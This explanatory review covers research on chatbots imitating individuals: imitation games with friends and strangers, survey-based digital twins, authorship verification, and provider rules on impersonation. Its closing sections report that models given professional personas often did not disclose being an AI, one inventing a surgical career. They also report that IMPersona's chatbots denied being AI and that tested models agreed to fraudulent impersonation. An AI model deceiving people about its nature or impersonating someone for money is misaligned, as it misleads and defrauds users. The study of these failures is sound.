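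Fine-tuning helped most with small talk, where tone and brevity matter, and retrieval and memory helped most with opinions. Combining fine-tuning with retrieval beat retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%. Even so, imitations built from the same archive could contradict each other on basic facts about the volunteer. When asked what films it liked, the fine-tuned version gave mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval version gave action and fantasy, and the combined version gave mostly science fiction.

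This is the best direct evidence of a gap between acquaintances and strangers, because both groups did the same task, but it comes from only one volunteer and twelve judges. The statistical tests treat each ranking as independent, although the same few people produced all of them. The tests can show that these friends saw a difference that these strangers missed, but not how large the gap would be for other people. The judges also saw only single answers and couldn't question anyone.

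### Against the target and his friends

None of the experiments described so far tested how well a human could do the imitation, and a chatbot's success is less remarkable if any friend could do the same. Wellyanto and colleagues addressed this with the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge shares a chat room with two other people under false names. One is the target, who behaves normally, and the other pretends to be the target. After at most ten minutes, the judge says which is which.

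Thirty students first played without a chatbot, in groups of three friends. They discussed set problems, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and were not allowed to ask unrelated personal questions. Judges identified the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, which is too close to 50% to show that they did better than guessing.

The judges were still confident, averaging 86% when they were right and 72% when they were wrong. Closeness did not clearly help, perhaps because friends who may be better at spotting an imitation are also better at producing one. The group with the strongest friendships got all three rounds wrong, while the two next closest groups got all of theirs right.

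The team then built a chatbot to imitate the lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. The prompt contained his short autobiography, his personality test results, notes on his writing habits and passages retrieved from an archive of 434,085 messages, about 39% of which he had written. Twenty of his friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years, took part and believed that all the players were human. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the team explained it to the friends afterwards.

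In one type of round, the judge chose between the chatbot and another friend pretending to be the author. The judges chose the chatbot in 7 of 10 rounds. In the other type, the judge chose between the chatbot and the author himself, and 7 of 20 judges chose the chatbot.

Neither result differs reliably from chance. The 7 of 10 result has a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 89%, so the chatbot may be much more convincing than a friend or slightly less convincing. The 7 of 20 result has an interval of 18% to 57%, so friends may usually catch the chatbot or may be unable to tell it from the author. If the true rate were 35%, an experiment would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of showing that it was below 50%. The human impersonators in the student games beat the real target in 13 of 30 rounds (43%), so there is no sign that the chatbot did better than a friend against the real person,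 though the players were different.

The judges' explanations are more informative than the scores. The chatbot was good at reproducing some of the clues the students had relied on. Of the seven judges who chose it over the author, five mentioned writing style and four mentioned personality.

But other judges noticed that it overdid the style. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with "Yo bruh", all formatted the same way, and used "let's gooooo" early in a conversation when the author usually saved it for the end. A chatbot imitating Ruth could misuse "crikey" in the same way, and only people who had read many of her messages would notice.

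The chatbot was also too passive. When one judge called it incompetent, it ignored the insult, and the judge found this suspicious because the author would have argued. Others complained of vague answers and tidy summaries of what everyone had said. The chatbot rarely used facts, whether true or invented. The author brought up New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party, and this helped the judge identify him. The chatbot had access to the same exchange but did not pick up the topic. The prompt may have caused some of this, since it instructed the model to stay on topic. The model repeated itself even though the prompt also instructed it not to.

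At the end, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected that one of the players was an AI. That number is hard to interpret because the question could have suggested the idea, and nobody asked players in an all-human game the same question.

An early version had shown that a person's style depends on whom they are writing to. The chatbot was polite and reserved when it drew only on the author's WhatsApp messages, which were mostly with family, but aggressively flirty when it drew only on his Tinder messages. A friend would presumably have found neither version convincing.

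The experiment also had serious design problems. The author had to answer two chats at once while each copy of the chatbot handled one, which may have made him seem less like himself. The rounds always came in the same order, so by the time the judges compared the chatbot with the author, they had already read the chatbot's messages in an earlier round, and half of them had spent that round imitating him. He had also built the system and recruited his friends as judges.

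The experiment did not test a version of the chatbot without the archive, which is the most important omission for persona prompting. It therefore cannot show whether ten years of messages made a large difference or whether a page of description would have worked almost as well.

### Passing as some human being

Press reports that chatbots can "pass as human" usually refer to a different kind of experiment, in which the chatbot does not imitate anyone in particular. The leading example is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The judges, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and said which was the human.

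Some models received only an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona prompt, with instructions to be an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games with the persona, compared with 36% without it. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, was taken for the human in 23% of games, which shows that the judges could detect a poor imitation.

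Judges still had trouble telling chatbots from people in longer conversations. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports a repeat of the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats. The newer GPT-5 scored 59%, Llama 3.1 405B scored 56% and ELIZA scored 17%.

These results show that a short persona prompt can greatly affect whether a chatbot seems human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but are worse at working out how to do so. In a general test, whoever writes the prompt can solve this by choosing any persona that works, as Jones and Bergen did when they tried five prompts in a pilot study and kept the best one. Someone imitating Ruth, a building manager who says "crikey", can't use the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang, even if it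 is the most convincing.

The judges had also never met the people they were comparing with the machine, so they couldn't check the replies against a familiar way of writing. The results hint that a little shared background helps judges spot the machine. Undergraduates, who were often paired with a fellow student, took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human in 69% of games, compared with 76% for online participants. For Llama, the figures were 45% and 65%. The UC San Diego paper mentions common ground, such as details of campus life, as a possible explanation. Such common ground is much weaker than knowing someone, and the two groups differed in other ways, but the difference fits what Guo and colleagues found.

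### Why the percentages cannot be ranked together

The judges in these experiments were answering different questions, so the results for GPT-4.5 (73%), the custom GPT (48%), the fine-tuned Llama (44%) and the Gemini chatbot (35%) can't be ranked against each other.

| Experiment | Judges | Task | Result for the imitation | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | Acquaintances | Choose between two written answers | 48% (best chatbot) | 50% by guessing |
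| Shi and colleagues | Acquaintances | Say whether one chat partner is human | 25% prompted, 44% fine-tuned | 71% for the real person |
| Guo and colleagues | Friends or strangers | Rank six written answers | Behind the real answer with friends, ahead of it with strangers | 17% by guessing |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Friends | Pick the target from two chat partners | 35% against the target | 50% by guessing |
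| Jones and Bergen | Strangers | Pick the human from two chat partners | 73% | 50% by guessing |

IMPersona reports pass rates, and the other experiments report selection rates. A pass rate depends on how suspicious the judges are. Judges who accept nearly everyone will give both the chatbot and the real person high pass rates. General suspicion doesn't affect a selection rate, because the judge has to pick one of two candidates.

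A rough conversion shows how misleading a direct comparison can be. Imagine a judge who decides separately whether each of two chat partners is acceptable. If only one is, the judge picks that one, and otherwise the judge tosses a coin. With a as the chatbot's pass rate and h as the real person's pass rate, the chatbot's selection rate would be:

selection rate = 1/2 + (a − h)/2

For the best fine-tuned model in IMPersona, a is 44% and h is 71%, which gives a selection rate of about 37%. That is almost the same as the 35% for the Gemini chatbot in the Personal Imitation Game, although the raw 44% looks clearly better. The best prompted model, which had a pass rate of 25%, would have a selection rate of about 27%. A judge who compared how suspicious the two partners seemed, instead of tossing a coin, would catch the chatbot somewhat more often. The raw percentages aren't enough to tell whether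 the Llama or the Gemini system is better. The converted rates don't show that the two are equally good either, because the targets, judges and conversations were all different.

The conversion is also impossible if the experimenters did not measure h, the rate at which judges accept real humans as human. Jones and Bergen mention an earlier test in which judges chatted with one partner at a time and took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time. The model was as convincing as a person if those judges also accepted real humans 77% of the time, but its equivalent selection rate would be only 41% if they accepted real humans 95% of the time.

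Selection rates depend on how many candidates the judges choose from. Random guessing would select each of two candidates 50% of the time, but each of the six in the Individual Turing Test only 17% of the time. If friends put the real answer first 30% of the time, it could be the most popular of the six even though they preferred an imitation in the other 70% of cases. Adding another good imitation would also lower the selection rates of the existing ones, even though their quality hadn't changed.

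A selection rate far from 50% in either direction means that the judges noticed a difference. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, so they could tell it apart from the real humans but drew the wrong conclusion, presumably because the persona matched their idea of a human better than the real humans did. For a private individual such as Ruth, a rate above 50% among friends would mean that the chatbot seemed more like her than she did, which could happen if it exaggerated her best-known habits and she was in an unusual mood.

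*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI copies of people, offers a way to distinguish such results. It splits "is this the same person?" into three questions and makes each answer depend on how long the test lasts, how deep the interaction goes and who the judge is. On this approach, "the chatbot passed" is incomplete without those details. A fuller statement might be that it passed a ten-minute test with people who had been the person's friends for three years, on a topic unrelated to their friendship.

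The experiments also differ in what judges may ask. ECHO allowed no questions, and the Personal Imitation Game banned unrelated personal ones. In IMPersona, judges could ask anything, and a simple question about the friend's whereabouts was among the most effective ways to catch a chatbot. Rules that keep an experiment from becoming trivial may therefore make the imitation look better than it would in a conversation between friends, where such questions come up naturally.

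### Old models and other recent trials

All four experiments on private individuals used models released in 2024 or earlier, although two of the papers appeared in 2026. As of late 2026, these models are several generations behind. Google has withdrawn the version of Gemini that Wellyanto and colleagues used, so nobody can repeat their experiment exactly.

Newer models would probably do better, since better models and prompts can reduce faults such as excess enthusiasm, stock phrases and ignored references. But improvement is not automatic. In IMPersona, OpenAI's o1, built for difficult reasoning, passed half as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the general test, GPT-5 did not exceed GPT-4.5's score, although its conversations were three times as long. The low pass rates of prompted models in IMPersona are therefore a poor guide to what a current assistant can do, and there is no later figure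 from the same test.

In a large trial published in July 2026 as *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had a model answer questions from *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme, as panellists who had appeared on it. Members of the British public saw the real and imitated answers together and rated both. According to 404 Media, a clear majority favoured the imitations for coherence and relevance, and more than half found them more authentic than the originals.

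The result resembles the strangers' verdict in the Individual Turing Test, with a much broader group of judges. It is weak evidence about private individuals, because people who appear on a national political programme tend to have a public record that a model can learn from in training. Their original answers were also spoken in a debate, and a transcribed spoken answer can easily look less coherent than a written one. Herbold and colleagues found that differences in style did not influence the ratings, whereas style was one of the main things friends relied on in the Personal Imitation Game.

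People who knew the target well have also tried imitations without being deceived. InternetUA's *Люди виявилися у захваті від «ШІ-привидів» померлих родичів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study at the University of Colorado Boulder with 16 people who had lost a close relative or friend. A researcher interviewed each of them about the dead person's life, character and memories, while a colleague typed the answers into a language model. The participants then spent about twenty minutes with each of two chatbots, one that spoke as the dead person and one that spoke about that person. They strongly preferred the first, and most wanted to use it again, though they worried that it could become too absorbing.

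The participants knew they were talking to a machine, had supplied the profile themselves, and had a reason to want the imitation to work, so this did not test detection. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports that in a small study of chatbots that imitate the dead, emotional fit seemed to matter more than perfect accuracy in making them feel real. A mistake about a shared memory, which could give an impostor away in the Personal Imitation Game, did not necessarily spoil the conversation for a mourner.

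## Measurements of opinions and writing style

Some researchers compare a chatbot's imitation directly with the target's own answers or writing, because approval from a mourner or friend does not show that the chatbot answered as the target would have. A friend, for example, may accept the wrong opinion if it comes in the right tone. These studies cover dozens to thousands of people and can measure opinions and style separately, but they do not test whether anyone would believe the imitation.

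### Twins built from surveys and interviews

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions. More than half were about personality, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning, money, biased judgement and shopping. In a fourth session, two weeks after the third, participants answered 88 of the questions again. The researchers made a digital twin of each person by putting that person's answers to the other questions in a chatbot's prompt, and asked it to answer the 88 as that person would.

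To score accuracy, the team divided the difference between two answers by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Participants reproduced their own earlier answers with about 82% accuracy, and the twins' accuracy was about 72%. Researchers often divide the twins' accuracy by the participants', which gives 88% and sounds close to perfect.

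In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins from interviews with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society, and the transcript went into the prompt for that person's twin. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than those in the experiments with friends. The twins answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The team left out questions that overlapped with the interview.

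| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always giving the most common answer requires no knowledge of the person, yet its "relative accuracy" would be 75% (its score divided by 79.5%, people's own consistency). Measuring improvement over that baseline is more informative. The best twins covered about two thirds of the distance between the baseline and people's own consistency.

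The self-written paragraph is the closest of these profiles to what a user might type into a chatbot, and it was almost useless for predicting opinions. A random fifth of each two-hour interview transcript, roughly 1,300 words, was enough to do better, with accuracy still at 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% when a model reduced the interviews to bullet points and removed the person's way of speaking. A profile can therefore convey much of what someone thinks without including their way of speaking.

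Richer profiles did not help with economic games played for money, such as deciding how far to trust another player. In these games, the twins' predictions were no closer to participants' actual choices than the sample average was.

### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the survey-based twins a harder test. They invited the *Twin-2K-500* participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. They registered the outcomes in advance, so they could not pick favourable ones afterwards.

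Accuracy averaged 0.748 for the full twins, 0.746 when the same model had only 14 demographic facts about the person, 0.734 when it had no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. Adding several hundred of the person's answers to the demographic facts raised average accuracy by only 0.002.

The full profiles made more difference to the correlation between twins and people, which averaged 0.197 with full profiles, 0.145 with demographic facts and 0.080 with no information. The last figure is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model could respond to the version shown.

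Correlation measures whether people who answer above average have twins that also answer above average. A value of 1 means the two sets of answers rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. In an invented example, five colleagues rate from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to let software screen their job applications, and three systems try to predict their answers.

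| | Own answer | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Omar | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Lena | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Piotr | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Grace | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy | | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Correlation | | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The first step in calculating the correlation for System B is to multiply each person's difference from the colleagues' average by their twin's difference from the twins' average. The results are 0 for Ruth, 2 for Omar, 0 for Lena, 2 for Piotr and −2 for Grace, which add up to 2. The largest possible total for answers with this much spread is 10, so the correlation is 2/10, or 0.2.

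System B gets the average exactly right because its errors cancel out. That might be enough for a company that only wants to know what staff think overall, but Grace's twin leans against something she favours. System A is more accurate than System B even though it predicts the same answer for everyone, which makes its correlation undefined. Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. System C gets every answer wrong, although it ranks everyone in the right order.

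A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation among people (0.197 squared). Even a perfect twin could not reach a correlation of 1, because people's answers change from one week to the next. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants' answers to survey questions with graded answers correlated at 0.76 with their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues asked different questions, so 0.76 only roughly indicates the highest correlation their twins could reach, but 0.197 is far below it. The twins' average also differed reliably from the human average in 105 of the 164 outcomes.

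Part of the problem is that the twins were too alike, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were also closer to those the model gave with no information about the person than to the person's own, and closer still to those it gave with only demographic facts. This supports the objection that a model may imitate a type of person instead of the individual.

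Peng and colleagues also found that the twins tended to answer factual questions correctly even where people did not. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) argues that a good twin should reproduce a person's gaps in knowledge. Their main results came from GPT-4.1. Using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, and no version exceeded a correlation of 0.232.

Park and colleagues got a more favourable result. Their twins with interview and survey data agreed with the person 73% of the time and with an uninformed model 64% of the time, whereas twins with only demographic facts agreed more often with the uninformed model. The interviews don't fully explain this result, because survey answers alone predicted attitudes about as well. The choice of questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey covers subjects such as religion, politics and family, and the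 profiles contained a lot of related material, while many of the 19 studies put people in unfamiliar situations. The poor results in the economic games fit this explanation. The newer model may also have contributed to the better result. If the explanation based on questions is right, a chatbot imitating Ruth would be most reliable on subjects close to those in her profile.

### Answers judged by the person imitated

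Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked people to rate imitations of themselves. The 20 participants were all in their twenties and were recruited through personal and professional networks. They chatted casually with a chatbot over several weeks, sending it an average of 159 messages. A model then answered five questions in each participant's name. Two were about wealth and community, and the participant had written the other three, which included questions like what love means.

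For each question, participants saw four answers without knowing how the model had produced them. One drew on the participant's chats, one on a questionnaire about their values, one on random values and one on values opposite to theirs. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). On a scale where a rating of 1 is 0% and a rating of 6 is 100%, the chat-based answers scored 77%, the questionnaire-based ones 73%, the random ones 51% and the opposite ones 35%.

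The 77% corresponds to an average rating of about 4.8, not to the share of answers that were right. With 20 participants, the gap between the chats and the questionnaire is too small to show which works better, but the gap between either and the random answers is large.

This task was easier than the one that produced a correlation of 0.20, which may explain why the results look much better. People can approve of a sensible answer they would not have given themselves, and some participants gave the random answers middling ratings because those answers were pleasant and general. One participant gave the top rating to both the imitation and its opposite because he agreed with different parts of each. The ratings also combined opinion with tone, so an answer could score well because its tone was right.

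A fluent explanation may also change what people say about themselves. One participant had rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6 for importance. The model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject in his chats. After reading the model's reasoning, he seemed to accept the lower rating and said he just didn't think about it. A person's approval of an imitation is therefore weaker evidence than a match with answers they gave beforehand.

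### How authorship tests decide

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) treats style as a person's individual language habits. Authorship tests compare these habits either to pick the most likely author from a list of candidates (attribution) or to decide whether two texts have the same author (verification). Checking a suspicious message is closer to verification.

Many authorship verification programs convert each text into a long list of numbers. They are trained on large collections of writing to give similar lists to texts by the same person. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara calibrated one of these programs on pairs of reviews by 2,144 Amazon customers. The average distance between two reviews was 0.197 when the same person wrote both and 0.371 when different people did. The threshold that best separated the two kinds of pair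 was about 0.265, so an imitation passes if its distance from the target's writing is below that. Given one pair of each kind, the program rated the same-author pair as closer about 96% of the time.

Forensic experts prefer a likelihood ratio to a pass-or-fail result. The ratio is the factor by which the measured similarity changes the odds that the target wrote the text. Ruth's friend, for example, applied a factor of four to "Dear all".

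### Emails, forum posts and blogs

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can imitate the style of ordinary authors from a few samples. They gave a model five texts by one of 400 authors and a neutral summary of a sixth, and asked it to write the sixth text in the author's style. A verification program then compared the imitation with the original. The table gives the results for the four models that also did the task from the summary alone.

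| Kind of text | Copies accepted, no samples | Copies accepted, five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 56–66% |
| Blog posts | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The program accepted almost as many news articles from models that had seen none of the journalist's writing as from models that had seen samples of it. Most of the models' high score for imitating journalists must therefore come from shared content or the conventions of news writing. The samples raised the acceptance rate for emails by about 11 percentage points, roughly the same as for blogs. Email has the highest final score mainly because its acceptance rate was already much higher without the samples.

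In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about email, although both teams used messages by employees of the energy company Enron. They had GPT-4o rewrite someone else's text in each target's style, then applied six authorship verification methods to the imitated emails, text messages and tweets. The methods rejected most of the imitations, with the lowest confidence for emails and the highest for tweets.

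The difference in results probably comes from the tests. Each copy in the study by Wang and colleagues had the same content as its original, so the two could look alike even if their styles differed. Zeng and Nini took the content from a different person, and three of their six methods masked topic words, so their result is better evidence about style. In both studies, though, imitated emails were closer to the target's writing than imitated informal posts were, perhaps because work emails follow conventions that a model has already learned.

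Elaborate instructions did not help much. Zeng and Nini found that a one-sentence request worked about as well as prompts that had the model list the author's habits or vote on several drafts. Wang and colleagues found that providing ten writing samples instead of two made little improvement. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text generally made the imitations less likely to pass as the author's, possibly because those samples showed a narrower range of the author's habits.

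Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Gupta and Ishihara tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 reviewers chosen for their consistent style. Most of the models still had difficulty imitating them. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves. The copying might deceive a reader who has not seen the originals, but it isn't evidence that the model can write new sentences as the target would.

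The most reliable predictor of success was how consistent the target's samples were. Distinctive writers were not reliably harder or easier to copy than typical ones. Ruth might therefore be a fairly easy target if she writes to everyone in the same short, lower-case style.

### Telling the copy from the original

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) measured how closely 1,000 generated texts matched the writing of the 50 bloggers they imitated. Higher scores mean greater similarity. Posts by the same blogger scored 0.756, and posts by two different bloggers scored 0.626. The generated texts scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against their targets, so they were less like the target's writing than another blogger's posts were.

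The copies did differ from one another. The program rated two copies of the same blogger as more similar than copies of two different bloggers about 92% of the time. The samples changed the model's writing, but all of it still looked like the model's own.

Zeng and Nini's explanation is that people reuse favourite words and constructions, while GPT-4o's copies had a more varied vocabulary than the people they imitated. Some verification methods rejected the copies more reliably than they rejected texts by other people. These methods may partly be detecting that a machine wrote the text, in which case a failed test does not prove that a human reader would find the text unlike the target's writing.

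Dedicated AI detectors also detect many copies, but their success varies by model and genre. Wang and colleagues used one, GPTZero, which labelled at least 99% of the real texts as human. It also labelled as human 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's email copies and 17% of GPT-4o's, but under 1% of GPT-4o's copies in the other genres.

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) compared two ways of telling the real continuation of a text from one written by GPT-4o. A program that analyzes writing style was right 82% of the time and GPT-4o itself 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. On podcast transcripts, the style program scored 100% and GPT-4o only 33%, so GPT-4o usually picked the fake. On fiction, GPT-4o scored 96% and the style program 70%.

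Using a model as the judge can also inflate an imitation's score. In one of Sawant's tests, a model described each blogger's style, an imitation was written from that description, and another model checked it for typical traits. The imitations showed 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts showed 43%. Sawant attributes this to circular scoring, since both models looked for the same kind of obvious feature. An imitation can score well on such a test by exaggerating these features. The chatbot that Wellyanto and colleagues built, for example, overdid its target's slang.

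More determined attackers may do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which strategic attacks with open models got up to 78% of impersonations past verification programs. The failures above therefore apply to simple prompting, the method most people would use.

### When nobody makes the comparison

All these tests compare the imitation with genuine answers or writing, which the recipient of a message may not have. Zeng and Nini describe a case from before chatbots in which Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. The emails fooled some of the recipients for a time, but forensic linguists later found that he used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

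A stranger would not even have old emails to reread. An inaccurate imitation can be worse for the target than an accurate one. If someone posts a chatbot's inaccurate answer under Ruth's name, it attributes to her an opinion she does not hold, and readers who have never met her have little reason to doubt it.

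## Tests of what chatbots refuse and disclose

A chatbot asked to message a stranger in Ruth's name might refuse to imitate her, or it might admit to being an AI if the stranger asks. Most providers have rules about imitation, disclosure or both. But those rules bind the customer, and a model can still produce text that its provider forbids.

### The providers' rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" but do not define impersonation. They also forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They give a photorealistic image and a voice as examples of a likeness, so it is unclear whether a writing style counts. OpenAI's *Service terms* are stricter about voices for one speech tool, whose customers may not reproduce anyone's voice without express consent, even if the result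 would confuse no one.

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, whether customers may impersonate a real person depends mainly on their purpose. They may not do so to attribute false quotes to that person, to hide where content came from or to make someone believe that a chatbot is a person. The policy exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". It also requires every consumer chatbot built on Anthropic's models to disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each chat or in the interface. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, had already recorded a similar clause against passing chatbots off as human in April.

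Meta's personal assistant, Muse, has its own terms, last updated on 8 September 2026. According to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*, the terms require users to be at least 18 and forbid non-consensual intimate imagery and violations of other people's privacy. OpenAI forbids non-consensual intimate "content", which is broad enough to include text, and Anthropic forbids erotic chats altogether.

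Character.AI lets users make characters for one another but bans impersonating real people, public or private, without their permission, according to ConductAtlas' May 2026 entry, *Impersonation Prohibition*. The tracker found the same guidelines in place on 21 October. The *Community Guidelines and Policies* of Cantina, a smaller service of the same kind, bar bots that impersonate real individuals "without their express consent" and make the creator responsible for the bot's name, description, avatar and prompts.

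The most detailed rule on private individuals comes from JanitorAI, a lightly moderated companion service. Its *Harassment* guideline, last edited on "05/11/2026" (probably 11 May), bans any content that recreates a real private individual, even with a disclaimer. It allows widely recognised celebrities but bans any depiction of influencers, streamers and sex workers, who do not count as celebrities however many followers they have.

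These rules would treat Ruth's farewell chatbot differently. The table compares it with two variants, on a plain reading of each text.

| Rule | Labelled chatbot, Ruth agreed | Labelled chatbot, nobody asked Ruth | Messages sent as if Ruth wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed | Probably allowed, unless it harasses her | Banned |
| Anthropic | Allowed | Allowed as disclosed fiction, unless it humiliates her | Banned |
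| Character.AI and Cantina | Allowed | Probably banned | Banned |
| JanitorAI | Banned | Banned | Banned |

All of the services forbid the deceptive messages. They differ on whether to allow an imitation that deceives nobody, and only those built around user-made characters give Ruth a say in it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on whether a chatbot may deny being a machine. Anthropic's policy addresses this directly, while OpenAI's bans deceit in general but has no specific rule, except that customers may not "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials".

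### Professional personas and the missing admission

A neurosurgeon persona can easily lead a model to claim a neurosurgeon's credentials. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2026), Diep, a researcher at Google, measured how often models given a profession still acknowledge that they are AI. Diep tested 16 open-weight models from seven developers. Each played a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small-business owner and a classical musician. For comparison, each also ran with an empty system prompt and with one that described a helpful AI assistant.

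In every conversation, the model answered the same four questions in the same order. The questions covered how it had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were and how it could justify its way of forming beliefs. The model was never asked outright whether it was an AI. Fifty conversations for each combination of model and persona produced 19,200 answers. Another model read each answer separately and recorded whether it acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that an AI was speaking.

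| System prompt | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

With the four professional personas, the models disclosed being an AI 36.2% of the time on average, and every model disclosed less often with a profession than without one. These figures somewhat overstate how readily the personas disclosed, because they include later questions about reasoning and limits. The neurosurgeon persona acknowledged being an AI in only 3.8% of its responses to the opening question, which asked how it had acquired its knowledge, and the financial adviser persona did so in 35.4%.

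Averaged over the four professions, the models ranged from acknowledging being an AI in 2.8% of their answers to doing so in 74.2%. Model size explained little of this variation, since rates differed by as much as 57 percentage points among models with 10 to 30 billion parameters. The same model's rate also varied by role, with gaps of up to 69 points between the financial adviser and the neurosurgeon. A provider that tests its chatbot without a persona, or with only one, therefore learns little about how it will behave with other personas.

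The wording of the personas may account for part of the difference between professions. The neurosurgeon's prompt mentioned renown, 25 years of experience and top medical centres, while the financial adviser's mentioned only hundreds of clients. Diep tried only one wording for each, so the effect of the profession can't be separated from the effect of a more impressive biography. The automatic scoring seems reliable enough for differences this large, since it agreed with Diep's own reading on 168 of 177 answers.

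The scoring recorded only whether an answer included the admission, so an answer without it did not necessarily contain a lie. Some answers did make false claims. In one conversation, the model described an invented career that included medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. It also acknowledged the limits of its knowledge, which would have made the career more believable.

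### How a role can hide the machine without an order to lie

None of the four personas included an instruction to conceal anything. The model likely doesn't disclose its training because it gives the reply its character would probably give. In the text it learned from, neurosurgeons who describe how they acquired their knowledge talk about medical school, so a model with a neurosurgeon persona is likely to do the same.

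Diep's second experiment fits this account. It kept the neurosurgeon persona and changed one phrase or sentence at a time, with 3,200 answers for each version.

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| No change | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" in place of "You are" | 12.4% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" added | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" added | 66.6% |

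A general instruction to be honest hardly helped, perhaps because the model applied it to the character, and an honest neurosurgeon can describe a residency truthfully within the story. The sentence about its "true nature" refers to the model itself. Calling the exercise roleplay made admissions rarer, possibly because the model took staying in character to be its task. Diep did not test these explanations, and the experiment can show only that the models were able to disclose while keeping the role.

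The added sentence raised disclosure by more than 10 points in 12 of the 16 models, but a third of all answers still lacked the admission. The changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5. All the models were open-weight, so the commercial assistants that most people use might do better or worse.

The personas were also unnamed professionals. A chatbot speaking as Ruth has two things to admit, that it is a machine and that it isn't Ruth. People would seldom ask about its expertise, and a routine question, such as whether the big room is free, wouldn't prompt it to admit either. IMPersona was a harder test in this respect, and its chatbots stayed in character even when judges asked whether they were AI.

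### Agreeing to deceive

In the best-known finding on refusals, Shi and colleagues report in the IMPersona paper that every model they tested readily agreed to deceptive impersonation when prompted, including inventing an emergency to get money.

This claim appears in a single sentence of the paper's introduction, as a warning about misuse, with no number of requests, wordings or refusals. It is therefore much weaker evidence than the paper's pass rates, which come from hundreds of timed chats. The sentence would be justified whether one attempt per model succeeded or all of them did. It does show that the safeguards on these models were not reliable at the time, even for a request that OpenAI and Anthropic both now forbid as fraud.

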